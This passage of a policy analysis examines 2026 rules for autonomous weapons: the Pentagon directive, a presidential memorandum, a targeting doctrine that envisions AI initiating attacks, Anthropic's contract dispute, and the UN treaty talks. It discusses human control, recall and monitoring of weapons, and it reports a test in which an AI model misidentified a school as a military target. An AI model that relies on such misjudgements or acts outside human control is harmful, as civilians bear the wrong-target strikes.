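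It also requires the weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The invented munition would therefore have to break off when its forty minutes ran out or a strong wind carried it outside the search box. But the rule would not protect a lorry that is inside the box twenty minutes into the search, because the software would detect no departure from what the commander intended.

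The rule on lost communications is stricter and narrower. It covers semi-autonomous weapons carried on uncrewed platforms, such as a drone whose operator has picked a target. If the link degrades or fails, the weapon must not select and attack a target that no authorised operator has chosen. A last-mile drone that lost sight of its target, a launcher, in smoke and searched for a similar vehicle to attack would break this rule.

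The rule doesn't cover the invented munition, because it is an autonomous weapon. The directive thus forbids the more limited weapon from choosing a target when it loses contact, but doesn't expressly forbid an autonomous one from doing so. The general duties on testing and human judgment still apply to the munition, as does a special review in which senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. These officials could require the munition to break off when its link fails, but a reviewer shouldn't assume they have.

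The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from that special review, along with certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need. Just Security notes that some weapons able to act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how crews use them. A change of policy could turn such a weapon into an autonomous one without changing its hardware.

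### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires an annual review of the directive. The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI, and it tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It says little about what the new directive should contain, beyond respect for the chain of command and consistency with the memorandum's own policies.

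The Pentagon had released no revised version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, and none is publicly known to have appeared by early December. The 2023 text remains the only public version, so outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, has changed. A reviewer who relies on that text should check whether the Pentagon has issued internal guidance that replaces parts of it.

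The memorandum defines "controllability" as the "ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". This is a good start because it covers outcomes as well as the system's own reports, but it sets no time limit. Under this definition, an army that found the burnt-out pipe lorry the next morning and corrected the software that afternoon would arguably have controlled the munition.

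Another clause requires the national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system their personnel depend on. The concern is reasonable, because a manufacturer could use an off switch in mid-battle, and an enemy might hijack the switch. But the requirement also delays halting a fleet when its weapons share a fault. If the maker of the invented munition discovered that its classifier mistakes pipe lorries for launchers, it couldn't ground the munitions itself and would have to persuade the military to do it. A contract could shorten that delay by naming an officer who takes such warnings at any hour and has the authority to stop launches.

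A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against a hurried update. He argued that the existing procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, can be stopped and resist enemy manipulation. He added that an allied country might close its bases to American forces if a hastily fielded weapon killed civilians there, which gives an enemy a reason to provoke such an accident. He also asked whether the Pentagon's group for autonomous warfare had any staff working specifically on civilian harm.

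Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon doesn't always follow its existing guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four of the 10 said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Only three of the 10 posts in the Pentagon office that promotes the principles were filled. The sample is tiny, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo, which carries less force than a directive. The uncertainty about monitoring still matters, because monitoring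 after deployment is how an army would find a shared fault.

Congress could make parts of the directive harder to change. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports on provisions in the annual defence bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Incident reports would be valuable because so little data exists on wrong-target strikes. Like the directive, the bill requires human judgment without explaining what that would involve, which is the directive's main ambiguity. ARI's five-second minimum would be more specific but, as the munition's timeline showed, too short.

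### A doctrine that expects AI to initiate attacks

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, its official guidance on how forces should choose what to hit, may affect the chance of stopping a wrong-target strike more than any of these rules do. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised version without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future contrasts today's practice, where a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

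In the invented munition's terms, this is a move from approval mode to veto mode, and perhaps later to full autonomy. On its illustrative figures, the move to veto mode would cut the share of wrong strikes prevented from 65 to 27 per cent, while letting the army carry out more of its correct strikes. The doctrine recognises part of the danger. It warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and says such systems raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

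The Pentagon replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. The Joint Staff said separately that the revision came from a multi-year process and included a stronger focus on reducing civilian harm. The reply describes current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but the reply doesn't rule that future out. "Critical operational decisions" could mean the decision to launch rather than the decision to hit a particular lorry, in which case a person would count as in the loop even if nobody could stop the munition after launch.

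The Pentagon is building a command to use such weapons in large numbers. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### Anthropic's refusal

One limit on autonomous weapons came from a supplier, Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, which provides AI to the Pentagon's classified networks. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance.

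According to NDTV, the company's stated reason was that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for what chief executive Dario Amodei called "fully autonomous weapons", and it also holds that humans should make the final decision to use force. Testing could in principle show that the reliability claim no longer holds. For now the Vals experiment supports this claim, because one of Anthropic's models usually mistook the Minab school for a military objective. The position that humans should make the final decision doesn't depend on test results, unless the company means only that they should do so until the models improve.

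In February and March, the government responded with what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive actions, including designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. The June memorandum went further by directing agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

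The government's best argument is that a company nobody elected has no place in the military chain of command. The memorandum stresses that this chain runs unbroken from elected leaders to the troops. If every supplier could decide which lawful operations its product may support, commanders couldn't plan around any of them. Anthropic's side can answer that agreeing to a limit in a contract is different from cutting off the product during a battle, because the military knows about the limit beforehand and can buy something else. The government's argument also doesn't address whether the models are reliable, and "any lawful use" settles little when states disagree about what Article 57 requires.

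The refusal has a narrower practical effect than the dispute suggests. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons but not to all targeting work. IANS, citing the Washington Post, reports that the US military used one of Anthropic's chatbots to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. In this kind of decision support, the safeguard is a person who checks the output. Small drones don't need a large language model to choose a target. The computer in the Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia ran on a small commercial module, and no AI company's contract terms would have prevented the drones from flying.

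### The text that governments agreed in September 2026

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that also regulates mines. In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to work out, by consensus, elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). An "instrument" can be a binding treaty or a political declaration, so the wording allowed states that favored either one to take part.

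The report the group adopted on 4 September states that compliance with the law of war requires control and human judgment. Presenting it to the September meeting, the chair said that it also describes the weapons it covers, sets out measures to reduce risk and deals with accountability. The risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The chair did not mention a duty to build weapons so that a person can intervene or deactivate them, although a short summary could omit one. Italy's delegate said that people exercise control and judgment "directly or indirectly". On that understanding, a crew could exercise control by setting the search box and the time limit, and the text does not settle the dispute about recall.

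Whether a weapon fits the description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair said this on the last day, according to the UN transcript. The description therefore covers a drone that can select targets by itself, even if its manual tells crews to choose every target by hand. A definition based on purpose would have left a loophole for such drones. Basing the description on capability also fits the evidence from Ukraine, where the same airframe and computer can either select targets or strike those a crew has chosen.

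The final text is weaker than the drafts. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) recorded points of provisional agreement, any of which delegations could reopen until they had agreed on the whole text. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported on the final day that it was unclear whether the talks would succeed. The Washington Post, as relayed by IANS, reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document that day. They reportedly removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and a provision that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack.

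That last provision seems to be a general requirement for approval mode. It would have done more to prevent wrong-target strikes than any provision that remained, though it would have needed an exemption for guns like Phalanx. Several delegations regretted other omissions. Norway said the report left out a requirement that a human authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and target parameters. Without such a rule, a munition's software might widen its own search box or target profile in flight. The report also dropped references to traceability, although investigators need a traceable record to find out why a weapon chose the wrong object.

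Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) nevertheless credits the report for including restrictions on systems that can't comply with the law. The text isn't binding, and Turkey stated for the record that even the paragraphs containing "must" only reflect a state's existing obligations.

### What the governments want, and why

Most governments explained their positions at the September meeting, and the International Committee of the Red Cross set out its own in a working paper, ICRC (2026).

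| Who | What they want | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | A binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on unpredictable ones, with limits on the rest | Users must be able to foresee and limit a weapon's effects |
| Treaty supporters, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland | Immediate negotiations on a new protocol | Ten years of talks have produced enough agreement, and separate national readings could undermine the law |
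| Russia | No new prohibitions or restrictions, with each state deciding how to exercise control | Existing law applies fully, and autonomy can reduce harm |
| United States | More detailed expert work and voluntary exchanges about national practice | How existing rules apply to these weapons needs further work |
| Singapore | An open mind on the next step, with more technical work as one option | A treaty without the main military powers would hardly be effective |

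The ICRC's proposals go furthest towards preventing misidentification. They would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and launchers. An ordinary lorry becomes a lawful target through its use, such as carrying shells, which a camera usually can't detect. Under the restriction, the software wouldn't have to make these hardest judgements. The restriction wouldn't prevent an attack on the pipe lorry, which the munition misidentifies as a launcher.

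Existing law applies, as Russia says, but it doesn't settle whether operators must be able to recall a weapon, which is why governments are arguing about it. If each state could choose its own form of control, an army could also send out drones with no receiver and call programming their route human control. Russia's claim that autonomy reduces harm is a forecast, like Heller's, and Russia gave the meeting no error rates to support it.

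The American position is harder to assess. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the United States, Israel and Russia opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". A year later the American delegate praised the group's paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance. The delegation reportedly helped delete "predictable" and "reliable", yet the Pentagon's directive requires weapons to function as anticipated in realistic conditions. The published record doesn't establish the American motive, but one explanation is that the United States accepts such standards for its own weapons and doesn't want an international text to define them.

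The most serious objection to a treaty is Singapore's, that a ban binding Austria and Ireland but not Russia or the United States would not restrain the biggest users. The supporters' best reply is that an older weapons treaty, the 1907 convention on sea mines, helped shape customary law even though its terms never strictly applied in a war. But this kind of influence is slow and depends on powerful states eventually accepting the standard.

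### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to Yeni Şafak, the conference's president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

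The experts now have a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to A News. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate one.

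Support for a treaty is broad, but the totals measure different kinds of support. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 that backed a treaty during the November conference. A News reports that 163 states backed an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument. A government can vote for that resolution without accepting that the instrument must be binding.

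These majorities could not decide the matter because the convention works by consensus, which lets any party block a proposal. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the Guardian, says that Russia led the opposition and used delaying tactics from the first day. Diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates looked for a compromise but would not commit to a binding protocol. The article also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. France had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, which is compatible with that preference if it had a political declaration in mind.

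Supporters could pursue a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the UN General Assembly, where one state can't veto negotiations, and governments agreed the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the convention after talks within it stalled. Staying within the convention keeps Russia and the United States in the negotiations but gives each of them a veto. A protocol adopted there would also take time to become binding. The 1996 mines protocol entered into force about two and a half years after governments adopted it. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in mid-2031.
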